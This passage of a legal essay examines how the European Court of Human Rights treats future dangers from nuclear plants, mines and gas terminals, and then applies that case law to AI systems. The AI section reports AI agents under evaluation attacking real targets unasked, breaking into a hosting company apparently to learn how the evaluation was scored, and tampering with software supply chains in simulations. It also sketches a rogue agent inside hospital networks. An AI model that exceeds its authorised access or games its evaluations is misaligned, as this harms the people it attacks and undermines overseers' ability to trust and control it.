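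The Court did not define the three adjectives. "Serious" presumably refers to the harm, which would be serious in a reactor accident. "Specific" seems to exclude hazards that come with nuclear power in general. "Imminent" concerns time, and the words "above all" suggest that the Court considered this requirement the most important.

The word "personally" also matters a great deal for this kind of technology. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill all 10,000 people living nearby. Over a ten-year licence, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 1,000 and the expected toll is ten deaths. But each neighbour's own chance of dying is also only about 1 in 1,000, spread evenly over the ten years. If the Court looks only at the danger to each applicant, it makes no difference how many others would die. In Tagayeva, by contrast, the Court considered the risk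 to all the schools in the area and took the size of the threat into account.

### Better evidence, same result

The lawyer who had represented the Mühleberg neighbours also represented the applicants in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000) at the European Court of Human Rights. They lived near Beznau II, a reactor in the canton of Aargau that had been running since 1971. In December 1994 the Federal Council dismissed more than 18,400 objections, over 99% of them photocopies, and renewed the reactor's licence for ten years on condition that the operator made safety improvements.

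This time the applicants relied heavily on a 1997 report by the Öko-Institut, a German institute for applied ecology. The institute found that all of Beznau II's systems for preventing nuclear accidents were very seriously flawed compared with those of more modern reactors in central Europe. Back-up components were not physically separate or protected from fire, the emergency cooling and power supply were below standard, and the plant was more vulnerable to a plane crash. According to the institute, Switzerland was accepting risks that other countries would no longer tolerate.

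The government called the institute partisan and relied on the Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate and an advisory safety commission, both independent of the operator. The Federal Council had also concluded that an accident was unlikely, citing a probabilistic safety analysis, which calculates how likely different accidents are. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited the plant in 1995 and found it in "very satisfactory condition", though they recommended further improvements.

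The Commission split 15 to 15, and its acting president cast the deciding vote against the applicants. The fifteen dissenters thought the institute's report established a specific and immediate danger. The Grand Chamber rejected that view by 12 votes to 5, finding that the report, like the expert opinions in the earlier case, did not show that the plant exposed the applicants personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger.

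The majority's reading of the evidence on imminence is defensible. A reactor can be less safe than newer ones and still be unlikely to fail, and the applicants' report, as the Court described it, compared designs without estimating when an accident might happen. But the Court had said it needed only to decide whether the applicants' arguments were "sufficiently tenable". It then weighed their report against the official ones, including inspections made after the government renewed the licence. A Swiss court could have done that with expert witnesses and cross-examination, and the applicants were complaining that no Swiss court had been allowed to.

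### Who decides about nuclear power

The Court gave a second reason in Athanassoglou. The applicants had written that every nuclear plant releases radiation in normal operation and called for "a decision of principle" on nuclear energy. The Court concluded that, to this extent, they were contesting the use of nuclear power itself, or at least trying to transfer the final decision on individual plants from the government to judges. It held that each state must decide through its own democratic processes how best to regulate nuclear power.

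This argument had already come up in the earlier case. Trechsel (1996), one of the Commission members who had voted against the neighbours, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel* that Article 6 did not apply to the dispute over Mühleberg because licensing a nuclear plant was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. In September 1990, Swiss voters had approved a moratorium on building new nuclear plants and rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear energy.

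The argument is a good reason to keep judges out of the decision to have nuclear power. It is a much weaker reason to keep them from deciding whether a particular reactor met the conditions in the Nuclear Energy Act. In the Mühleberg case the Court had described the licensing decision as "more akin to a judicial act than to a general policy decision", and it repeated that description with approval in Athanassoglou. Judge Foighel, who dissented in the Mühleberg case, accepted that Article 6 does not cover the government's political choices, but saw nothing in the Convention to stop a court from reviewing whether the government had kept to the law.

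### Accidents that give no warning

Judge Pettiti wrote the main dissent in the Mühleberg case, and six judges joined him. He complained that the majority had not explained why the applicants had to prove from the outset that the danger was imminent. In his view, a genuine dispute and a likelihood of risk and damage should have been enough for a hearing, and he asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. He recalled that fallout from Chernobyl was still affecting western Europe in 1997, and that several governments had lied about incidents at power stations.

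Pettiti also quoted the applicants' point about iodine tablets, which reduce the amount of radioactivity the body absorbs. The authorities had given the tablets in advance to people in the zone closest to the plant, but planned to give them to everyone else only if an accident happened. This difference is good evidence that the danger was specific, because the authorities themselves treated the neighbours as more exposed than other people in their emergency plan. It gives little indication of whether an accident was imminent.

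The five dissenters in Athanassoglou thought it "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger" from inherently dangerous installations, since past nuclear disasters had been unforeseeable or at least unforeseen. Neighbours cannot prove that a reactor's cooling system is about to fail while it is still working, and once it is about to fail, they need an evacuation and have no time for a lawsuit. A rule that requires proof of imminent danger therefore tends to exclude them while a court could still help.

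Two of the three judges who thought the London police had failed the Osman family also dissented in these cases, Lopes Rocha in Balmer-Schafroth and Casadevall in Athanassoglou. The Athanassoglou dissenters focused less on imminence than on their objections that national courts should have assessed the link between the nuclear plant and the applicants' rights, and that the European Court had acted as a court of first instance on technical questions.

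The majority had a legitimate worry about an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anybody can bring in the general interest. With 28,000 objectors to one plant, some limit was necessary. But the Swiss authorities already had one that did not require proof of imminence. They let people in the closest zone take part in the proceedings and excluded objectors who lived much further away.

The applicants in Athanassoglou also made a strong argument for distinguishing a right to have a judge examine the licence from a right to have the plant closed. They argued that proof of a serious risk should be enough for a hearing, because if people had to prove imminent danger just to be heard, the hearing would have little left to decide. In Kotilainen, the Court later accepted weaker evidence of danger because the precaution it required was light. Giving neighbours a hearing is likewise a much smaller burden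 on a state than closing a power station.

### What the rulings mean for the right to life

The Court uses the formula to decide whether a dispute is close enough to a person's rights for Article 6 to guarantee access to a court, not whether a state has protected life. It did not apply the Osman test in either case. A government that quotes "serious, specific and imminent" as the standard for a breach of Article 2 is therefore taking the phrase out of context.

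One passage in Athanassoglou directly concerns Article 2. Article 13 guarantees a remedy only to people with an arguable claim that the state has violated another Convention right. The Court held that the applicants had no arguable claim under Article 2 or Article 8 in relation to the licensing decision "as such", because the connection was too remote. This finding is more damaging than a loss on the merits, since a claim can be arguable and still fail. However, the Court expressly left open what would happen if someone had an arguable claim about the operation of the plant.

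The date of the evidence could also matter. Weeks before the judgment, the applicants told the Court that staff at a British company had falsified safety data on nuclear fuel for Swiss and other customers. They said that Japan had refused the fuel, Germany had shut down a reactor, and the operator of Beznau II had done nothing. The Court found that this did not show an imminent danger either, and noted that the fuel was delivered after the licensing decision. Under the operational duty, the timing would not excuse a regulator that ignored such a warning, because officials would have to respond to what they learned after granting the licence. The applicants would still have to show that the defective fuel created a real and immediate risk.

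The framework duty is more promising, because it applies even when no particular accident is expected. But people who have not yet been harmed must first persuade the Court that the threat to their lives is serious enough for Article 2 to apply. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide on Article 2, the threat was serious enough for a man whose attacker threatened to kill him while trying to break down his door with an axe, but not for a politician who said that a newspaper article had put his life at risk. Former shipyard workers in Malta who had been exposed to asbestos also fell outside Article 2, because their current conditions were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to cancer.

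A healthy person living near a working reactor would probably face the same obstacle. After a fatal accident, the victims' relatives could challenge the licence and the inspections without showing that anyone knew the accident was coming. The same defects would therefore be much easier to complain about once people had died. Pettiti objected to something close to this, although he was writing about a different article of the Convention.

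### Judgments since 2000

The Court has not overruled either decision. It followed the same approach in Czech cases in 2006 and 2010, where it considered the environmental effects hypothetical. In the Swiss climate case of 2024, the government again argued that the danger to the applicants was not imminent and that the effect of the measures they wanted was too uncertain.

The Grand Chamber softened the formula in reply, saying that judges must take account of the special nature of climate risks, including the possibility of irreversible harm. If future harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the authorities act, people should not be kept out of court solely because it is not strictly imminent. The association of older women won under Article 6 because the Swiss courts had not properly examined its claim that the state was failing to carry out existing climate law.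 But the Grand Chamber relied on Balmer-Schafroth when it rejected the complaints of four individual members, and under Article 2 it still required applicants to show a "real and imminent" risk.

This change would not have helped the neighbours of Mühleberg or Beznau II much. The Court relaxed the imminence requirement for harm that is very likely but some way off. A reactor accident could happen tomorrow but probably never will, so the neighbours would have failed on probability even if the Court had dropped the word "imminent".

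Residents may have better prospects relying on a different right. In the climate case, the Court accepted that a right to environmental information or public participation in national law may be a civil right under Article 6. A dispute over whether the authorities withheld a safety report might not require proof that the reactor was about to fail. The Court has also been more willing to consider future industrial danger under Article 8, as it did for people living near a Turkish gold mine.

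## Taşkın, Tătar and Hardy: future danger under Article 8

The neighbours of the two Swiss reactors lost because they could not show that an accident was imminent. Four years after the second of those judgments, villagers who feared a gold mine in Turkey won Taşkın without showing that harm was imminent. The Court decided the case mainly under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life and the home.

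### What Article 8 offers and what it costs

Article 8 does not mention pollution, but the Court extended it to pollution in *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994). The applicant lived a few metres from a waste treatment plant and complained that her town council had done nothing about the nuisance. The Court held that severe pollution can affect people's well-being and stop them enjoying their homes even if it does not seriously endanger their health. An applicant under Article 8 therefore need not prove a threat to life. The Maltese shipyard workers whose asbestos exposure fell outside Article 2 won under Article 8 instead.

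Under Article 8, however, the state can weigh other interests against the applicant's. The article's second paragraph allows interference with the right for purposes including the economic well-being of the country, and Article 2 has no such clause. The Court also leaves governments a wide margin of appreciation in environmental matters. *The Doctrine of Positive Obligations as a Starting Point for Climate Litigation* (Braig and Panov, 2020) describes how these rules worked against the applicants in *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), who lived about 12 kilometres from Heathrow Airport and could not sleep because of night flights. The Grand Chamber weighed their disturbance against the economic value of an airport that operates around the clock, noted that they could move house without much loss, and found no violation.

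The Court can examine both the substance of an environmental decision and whether the authorities reached it fairly and gave due weight to the people affected. The wide margin usually protects the government on substance. Applicants have a better chance on procedure, and the Turkish villagers won on that ground.

### The gold mine at Ovacık

In October 1994 the Turkish environment ministry allowed a company to extract gold with cyanide at Ovacık, near the town of Bergama. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), most of the ten applicants lived in a village 300 metres from the mine, where they kept livestock or grew tobacco and olives.

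Turkey's Supreme Administrative Court ruled against the permit in May 1997. Relying on the environmental impact report and other expert reports, it noted that the soil was permeable, the area was prone to floods and earthquakes, and the inhabitants used the groundwater. It thought the company's safety measures could not eliminate the risk from cyanide. The authorities took until February 1998 to close the mine. The prime minister then commissioned a new report, in which ten scientists concluded that better technology had removed the dangers or reduced them below acceptable limits. Production resumed in April 2001. In March 2002 the Council of Ministers approved it in an unpublished decision, citing the mine's 362 jobs and the prospect of six more mines.

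In Strasbourg, the government argued that the risk was hypothetical because it might materialise only in twenty to fifty years. This misdescribed the evidence. The Supreme Administrative Court had noted that the risk of seepage "may last twenty to fifty years", which means harm could occur from the first year. The European Court did not comment on the difference, and its reasoning did not depend on when the harm would occur. In Taşkın, it held that Article 8 applies when an environmental impact assessment has identified dangerous effects to which people are likely to be exposed, if the link with their private and family life is close enough. Otherwise, it reasoned, the state's duty to protect them would be meaningless.

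The villagers also won under Article 6, where the government had again argued that the danger was not imminent. The Court cited both Swiss nuclear judgments for the general rule, but found the villagers' rights directly at stake because Turkey's Supreme Administrative Court had established the scale of the risk. The European judges therefore did not have to assess the science. The Swiss applicants had only their own experts, whom their government contradicted.

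The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether the mine was too dangerous to operate. It also found no fault with how the authorities had prepared the original permit, since there had been a long impact study and a public meeting, and residents could see the documents. Turkey violated Article 8 because its authorities disobeyed the Turkish court judgment against the mine, and so made those safeguards useless. Each applicant received €3,000. If the Turkish courts had sided with the mine, the villagers might well have lost in Strasbourg on the same evidence about cyanide.

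### Precaution after the spill at Baia Mare

Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, who had no such national judgment in their favour, lived 100 metres from a plant in the Romanian city of Baia Mare that used cyanide to recover gold from old mining waste. The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009) sets out what the authorities knew before they licensed the plant.

A 1993 impact study listed a dam collapse as one way cyanide could reach rivers and groundwater. The study found no risk of poisoning as long as the plant followed the rules and had no accident, but acknowledged that the plant's emissions of dust and cyanide vapour could not be estimated. It still concluded that the investment was worthwhile, with an expected profit of $8.8 million for the state and about 54 new jobs. Residents raised the dangers at two public meetings in late 1999, but the records of the first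 contain no answers, and nobody presented an impact study at the second. The plant received its environmental permit on 21 December.

On 30 January 2000 about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped and flowed through Hungary and Serbia into the Danube. An expert task force set up after the accident blamed ponds designed without an emergency overflow, permits that ignored the local climate, and staff who checked the water level only by eye. It found no direct evidence that the spill had harmed people's health.

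The Tătars could not prove that cyanide had made Paul's asthma worse. The Court accepted this, but held that a serious and substantial risk to their health and well-being was enough to oblige the state to act. According to the Council of Europe's summary, *Tătar v. Romania*, Romania had failed to assess the risks properly and to take suitable measures. The ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) reports that the judges were unanimous, and describes the ruling as further defining states' duties on precaution and public information.

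The Court drew here on the precautionary principle, which Judge Pettiti had wanted it to strengthen in the Mühleberg case, twelve years before Tătar. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, a state facing a risk of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures. Officials must still decide which measures are proportionate, and the principle gives them little help with that. It also sets no threshold for how strong a suspicion must be before it counts as a risk.

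Tătar is an imperfect test of the principle because the dam had already burst by the time of the judgment. In a later case, the Court explained that the lack of an official finding on the degree of risk had not been fatal to the claim because the applicant had tried to use the national remedies and the spill had left unusually high readings of toxic substances nearby. An actual accident therefore supplied the evidence of risk that the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling had supplied in Taşkın. The Court has nevertheless kept the point about scientific uncertainty, and applied it to the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about illegal waste dumping near Naples.

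### Liquefied gas at Milford Haven

Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile lived in the Welsh port of Milford Haven, where two companies' projects for importing liquefied natural gas won approval between 2003 and 2004. They feared that a tanker would collide with another ship in the harbour and that the escaping gas would catch fire or explode. Nobody claimed that the terminals would cause pollution in normal operation, and Hardy and Maile had neither a favourable judgment nor an accident to rely on.

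In *Hardy and Maile v. the United kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2012), the government argued that the probability of an accident was extremely small and that "the mere possibility of harm" did not make Article 8 apply. The applicants replied that they could not state the level of risk because the authorities had never assessed it properly, and that Article 8 would be pointless if it applied only after an explosion.

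The Court found Article 8 applicable without estimating the probability of an accident, because the terminals' potential risks were closely enough linked to the applicants' homes and private lives. It relied on signs that the authorities regarded the terminals as hazardous. The projects needed a special consent for dangerous substances and an environmental impact assessment, and they fell into the strictest category of the rules on major accidents. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, had concluded in a paper that gas from a ship at the jetty could engulf the town.

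On this reasoning, people living beside a nuclear reactor should also be able to rely on Article 8. Yet in Athanassoglou the Grand Chamber did not find such a claim about a reactor's licence even arguable. The Court did not mention that ruling in Hardy when it decided that Article 8 applied at Milford Haven, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile. Hardy is the later decision, but the Grand Chamber is the higher authority.

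The applicants then lost on the merits. The Court gave the state a wide margin of appreciation and asked whether it had a proper regulatory system. It called the framework "coherent and comprehensive", citing the planning rules, the consent for hazardous substances, operators' duties to prevent major accidents, the port authority's control over shipping and the certification of tankers. The regulator and the port authority had carried out extensive studies, including simulations in which pilots manoeuvred a large tanker in different winds and tides. The national courts had judged the studies adequate, and the European Court saw no manifest error.

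This answer is incomplete. The residents complained that no independent regulator had assessed the danger of a gas leak from a ship, and they did not object to the assessment of accidents on land. The safety regulator had said in a paper that it lacked the data on how often a leak from a ship might occur. The port authority had studied collisions, and the regulator had studied what escaping gas would do if it leaked on shore, but an expert for the applicants found that nobody had brought the information together in a convincing analysis. The Court replied that his report came too late for the British proceedings and was only one opinion among several possible. It also relied on an English appeal judge who had wrongly believed that the regulator had assessed a major leak from a moored ship. The judge later said that his mistake made no difference, because a leak on shore would be about as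 close to people's homes. That reason addresses distance but not the likelihood of a leak from a ship.

Still, the Court was reviewing a decision that several competent bodies had examined, and the authorities kept the power to revoke the consents if new evidence emerged. The complaint about secrecy also failed, because the developers had published long environmental statements and the applicants had used freedom-of-information rules to obtain two more reports. Those reports were heavily redacted, but the applicants had not shown that they challenged the redactions.

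### The threshold and the state's answer

These cases require an applicant who complains of future harm under Article 8 to show a serious hazard closely linked to his own home or private life. The best evidence is official, such as an impact assessment, a court's finding or a regulator's warning, though a past accident may be enough instead. He does not have to prove that the harm is imminent or give its probability. But the claim will fail if the danger is negligible compared with the ordinary environmental hazards of living in a modern city.

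The state must then show that it investigated the likely effects before it approved the activity, and that it weighed them fairly against other interests, taking residents' views into account. It must publish the conclusions of its studies and enough information for people to judge the danger themselves. People who think the authorities gave their interests too little weight must be able to go to court, and the authorities must obey the ruling. The state does not need complete data on every aspect of the project. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction over a serious risk, but it also does not prevent a government from approving a risky project after proper study. The applicants in Hardy asked the Court to apply Article 8 "in a precautionary way", but the Court's assessment of their complaints did not mention the precautionary principle.

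Under Article 8 the harm plainly need not be as likely or as imminent as the Osman test requires. Nobody at Milford Haven could have shown a real and immediate risk to life. But applicants who meet the Article 8 threshold get less protection. Under Osman the state must take reasonable measures to avert the danger, while in these cases the Court mostly checked whether the government had studied the danger, told people about it and let them object. A government that does all this can normally go ahead with the project.

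The difference is limited because Article 2 also includes a framework duty to regulate dangerous activities. In the Tyrnauz mudslide case the Court said that, for such activities, the duties under the two articles largely overlap. The applicants in all three Article 8 cases had also invoked the right to life. In Taşkın the Court found it unnecessary to examine that complaint separately, and in the other two it considered only Article 8. It therefore did not have to decide whether the danger was serious enough for Article 2, and none of the three judgments establishes when a remote chance of many deaths falls under the right to life.

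Article 8 is stricter about the connection between the danger and the person complaining. In *Case of Cangi and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that only applicants who lived or owned property near another mine using cyanide could rely on Article 6. It excluded campaigners from further away, even though they described themselves as a public watchdog. That ruling concerned access to a court, but Article 8 similarly requires a direct effect on the applicant's home, family or private life.

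The requirement works well for a mine or a gas terminal but badly for a danger that threatens everyone equally. If a factory exposes the 3,000 people living around it to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, the expected number of deaths is 0.03 a year. If another activity exposes all 60 million inhabitants of a country to the same chance, the expected number is 600 a year. Yet the factory's neighbours have the easier claim, because they can show that they live near the factory, while nobody in the second case is closer to the danger than anyone else. The Grand Chamber has partly solved this problem for climate change by letting an association sue.

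The balancing exercise also fits mass death poorly. In Hatton, the Court could weigh some people's sleep against an airport that benefited the rest of the country. If an activity could kill a large part of the population, the same people would enjoy the economic benefit and bear the risk. Weighing individuals against the community then gives judges little guidance, and the wide margin of appreciation leaves most of the decision to the government.

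## When a particular AI system could meet the test

Under Article 8, it is usually enough for officials to study a danger and consult the public, but the operational duty requires more of them when they know that an AI system poses a real and immediate risk to life. In *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how the two treaties apply to AI, the Council of Europe expects the Court to deal with AI-related cases. The guide cites Osman as authority that states may have to protect people from foreseeable risks, but gives no example of an AI system dangerous enough to create that duty.

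### Six conditions from the earlier cases

| Condition | Enough in an earlier case | Too little in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| A known source of danger | In Tagayeva, an armed group whose members officials could not name | In Finogenov, a separatist movement's record of past attacks |
| A specific route to death | In Rabone, suicide by a patient who had recently attempted it | In Osman, vandalism and cryptic remarks |
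| A sign that the route is open now | In Tagayeva, fighters gathering days before a school ceremony | In Fernandes de Oliveira, a long illness without current signs of suicidal intent |
| An exposed class of people | In Mastromatteo, members of the public whom a prisoner on leave might meet | In Gardner, care-home residents during a pandemic |
| An authority that knew or ought to have known | In Maiorano, police who were following the killer | In Kotilainen, a distant police department that had heard of an old plan |
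| A reasonable measure within its powers | In Opuz, seizing weapons or ordering a violent husband to stay away | In Osman, detaining a suspect without enough evidence |

No judgment lists the conditions in this form. Strength on one condition can make up for some weakness on another, as the known date and area did in the Beslan case.

The suicide cases show that the source of the danger does not have to be a criminal. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes could therefore be a source of danger even if nobody intends any harm.

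But officials learn less from identifying an AI system than from identifying a gunman. When the Russian ministries learned of the fighters, they learned who was dangerous and what those people planned. A powerful model that millions of people use is more like a type of gun. Officials may know what it can do and still not know whether anybody is about to kill with it, so they need evidence about a user or about what the system is doing.

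### What European authorities know

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable AI systems. Its cyber evaluation has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

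On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its own cybersecurity scale. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had improved substantially on easy, medium and hard attacks against real software and hardware, but had solved none of the hardest. Later that month the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people install. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

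Some systems have also attacked real targets during testing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR counted about 700 agents in the attack and thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. In a separate evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The agents attacked real people and organisations, though AISI was not aware of any real-world harm from that incident.

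These events are good evidence that the systems can break into computers and sometimes do so unasked. They are weak evidence of a risk to life, because none of the reported targets was keeping anybody alive. The November attack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline is weak evidence for the same reason. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled that attack.

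The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the head of MI5 has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for such weapons. Anthropic wrote in its June system card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

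Ministers have known of the general danger for some time. In April, Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). But that warning covers every hospital, power station and waterworks in the country, and it identifies no attacker or target for officials to act on.

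### What the authorities can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information, get access to models to evaluate them and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its first use of the law, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

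Developers must tell the European Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may hear of a dangerous system before the public does. It is less clear whether the Commission could order changes to that system, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a company can use a model internally for months without selling it. The Commission's capacity is also limited, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

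The United Kingdom has no statute of this kind. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed in their November report that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Because access is voluntary, companies can refuse it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

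The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government's plans are more modest so far. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that a coming Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

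The lack of a frontier AI law could help the government defend a claim under the operational duty but hurt it under the framework duty. The operational duty only requires officials to use the powers they have, so a minister could reply that nobody had the legal power to stop a particular release. In Kurt the majority partly accepted such an answer about Austrian schools. Under the framework duty, the missing law is itself the ground of complaint, and a parliamentary report listing the gaps makes it harder for the government to say it had not noticed them.

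### Developers outside the Convention

Most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach, as the committee put it. This limits what European governments can do, but they must still protect just as many people. For example, a patient in a Manchester hospital is on British territory even if an attack on the hospital comes from California.

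If the developer will not cooperate, the authorities can still isolate the hospital's network, warn other hospitals and arrest anyone in Britain who is involved. They can also ask the American government for help, which takes little effort. European authorities may be able to act against a foreign company if it has customers or staff in Europe, and the Commission sent its information requests to firms on three continents. But a European state would not breach Article 2 by failing to do something that only the American or Chinese government could do.

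People abroad have a weaker claim. On the day the Court ruled against Switzerland over climate change, it decided *Duarte Agostinho*, in which young people in Portugal complained about greenhouse gas emissions from more than thirty other states. It held that the young people were not within those states' jurisdiction. So a patient in Croatia probably could not complain that Britain had let a London laboratory release a dangerous system, even if Croatia had no way of stopping it.

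The EU is not a party to the Convention, so a complaint about a dangerous model on the European market would have to name a member state. The Commission might have the power to order corrective measures and hold safety documents that the defending government had never seen. The applicant would have to show that national officials had their own information, or ought to have asked for it, and that they could have pressed the Commission to act or protected people in some other way.

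### A named group preparing a biological attack

Suppose the British police receive reliable intelligence that a named group in Leeds is using an AI model to solve problems in growing and spreading a pathogen. The group has bought laboratory equipment, but the police don't know when or where it plans to attack.

Most of the conditions are clearly met. The police know who is dangerous and how they intend to kill. Preparations are under way, and Kurt supports treating the risk as immediate even if no time or place is known, though that case concerned domestic violence. The potential victims are members of the public, as in Mastromatteo.

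The likelihood of death is more doubtful. Growing and spreading a lethal pathogen is difficult, and many groups that tried would fail. The model matters because it might correct the mistakes that would have stopped them. However, Anthropic's assessment concerned well-resourced attackers, so it is a poor guide to what six amateurs could achieve.

Suppose the group has a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average. The expected toll is 20 deaths. Melanie Rabone had a 5% chance of suicide when she left hospital, which is an expected toll of 0.05 deaths. But the chance that anyone dies is lower in Leeds than it was for her, and no court has held that a large toll can make up for a small probability. Tagayeva gives the idea some support, because the Court took the size of the threat into account.

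The police would have several measures available. Preparing a terrorist act is a crime in Britain, so if they had reasonable suspicion they could arrest the suspects before any pathogen existed. They could also watch the group, seize its equipment, or ask the developer to close the group's accounts and preserve its conversations. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, the developer could not take it back, and the police would have to rely on arrest, surveillance and seizure.

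The operational duty would very probably apply here, as it would if the group were working from a textbook. But it would not normally require the government to make the developer withdraw the model from all its users, because that would burden millions of people when the police could deal with the group directly.

A government could reasonably argue that many people ask chatbots alarming questions, that few of them could make anything dangerous, and that an early arrest might expose an informant or alert accomplices. These are good reasons to leave the timing and method of intervention to the police, who also have discretion under Tagayeva, but they do not excuse ignoring a named group that has bought equipment. The government's argument would be much stronger if the police had only a record of the questions. The group would then resemble the student at Kauhajoki, and officials might have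 to take at most a light precaution, such as an interview.

### An agent loose in hospital networks

Suppose that security staff find an unauthorised AI agent that has been active for a week in the networks of four public hospitals. They do not know who started it, or whether that person still controls it.

Attackers have already used agents in similar ways. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said an attacker had used AI agents to enter the systems of at least 15 Argentine health organisations and had taken medical records from at least one, according to Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026). Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* describes an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company and reached a hospital database that still had its default password. That account comes from a security firm, and no third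 party has verified the scale of the breach.

Stealing records invades patients' privacy but does not normally endanger their lives, so the operational duty depends on what else the agent can reach. An agent that could change the dose from an infusion pump or switch off a blood refrigerator could kill somebody within hours. The refrigerator is a realistic example. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) reports that in October hackers raised the temperature in more than 700 French supermarkets to spoil the food, which made people worry about hospital cold stores.

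If the agent can reach equipment of that kind, the other conditions are easy to satisfy. The danger already exists, so it is "present and continuing" in the sense that British courts use. The people at risk are the patients in four hospitals. Staff know about the intruder, and they could not plead ignorance of what it can reach if they had never checked. The Court has so far required a formal risk assessment only in domestic violence cases, but checking whether an intruder can alter drug doses is an obvious step under the ordinary words "ought to have known".

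Deciding what to do is harder, because disconnecting a hospital is also dangerous. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics after a cybersecurity incident in October. The reasonable course might be to isolate the pumps, pharmacy and blood store at once and keep the other systems running while specialists trace the agent. A hospital that weighed these dangers but chose badly would have a much better defence than one that waited a week to hold a meeting.

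The framework duty would also apply to the conditions that let the agent in. A regulator that never checked whether hospitals changed default passwords might have failed to supervise them properly. Unpatched software is not always the hospital's fault, because a patch may not exist yet. When researchers working with AI found a serious flaw in the programming language PHP, a fix was released 71 days after their first report. A hospital waiting for a patch can still prepare to treat patients without its computers.

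The government could reply that hospitals often lose their computer systems and keep treating patients. The National cites a count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, so the risk to any one patient may seem too small to count as real. This reply holds if the agent can only cause delays, but not if it can silently change a prescription. A second reply, which is harder to answer, relies on Lopes de Sousa Fernandes, where the Court refused to hold states responsible for ordinary mistakes by hospital staff under a sound set of rules. A slow response by a hospital's computer department may look like such a mistake. But a medical error arises during treatment, whereas this danger comes from an intruder that staff have found, so the Osman test fits better. No Strasbourg judgment has settled the point.

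### An unreleased model with no known misuser or target

Finally, suppose a developer tells the British government that one of its unreleased models has reached the highest level on the developer's own scale of cyber capability. AISI tests the model and agrees. Only the company's staff can use it, and nobody knows of any plan to misuse it.

The government knows the system and has good evidence of what it can do, but the case on the other conditions is much weaker. The model could help an attacker to kill through a power failure, a hospital shutdown or a poisoned water supply, but nobody has begun to use it for any of these. Everyone in the country is exposed to much the same extent. The neighbours of Beznau II, who lost under a different article, could at least point to a reactor near their homes. People worried about this model would have even less evidence that they were at particular risk.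 The operational duty probably does not arise.

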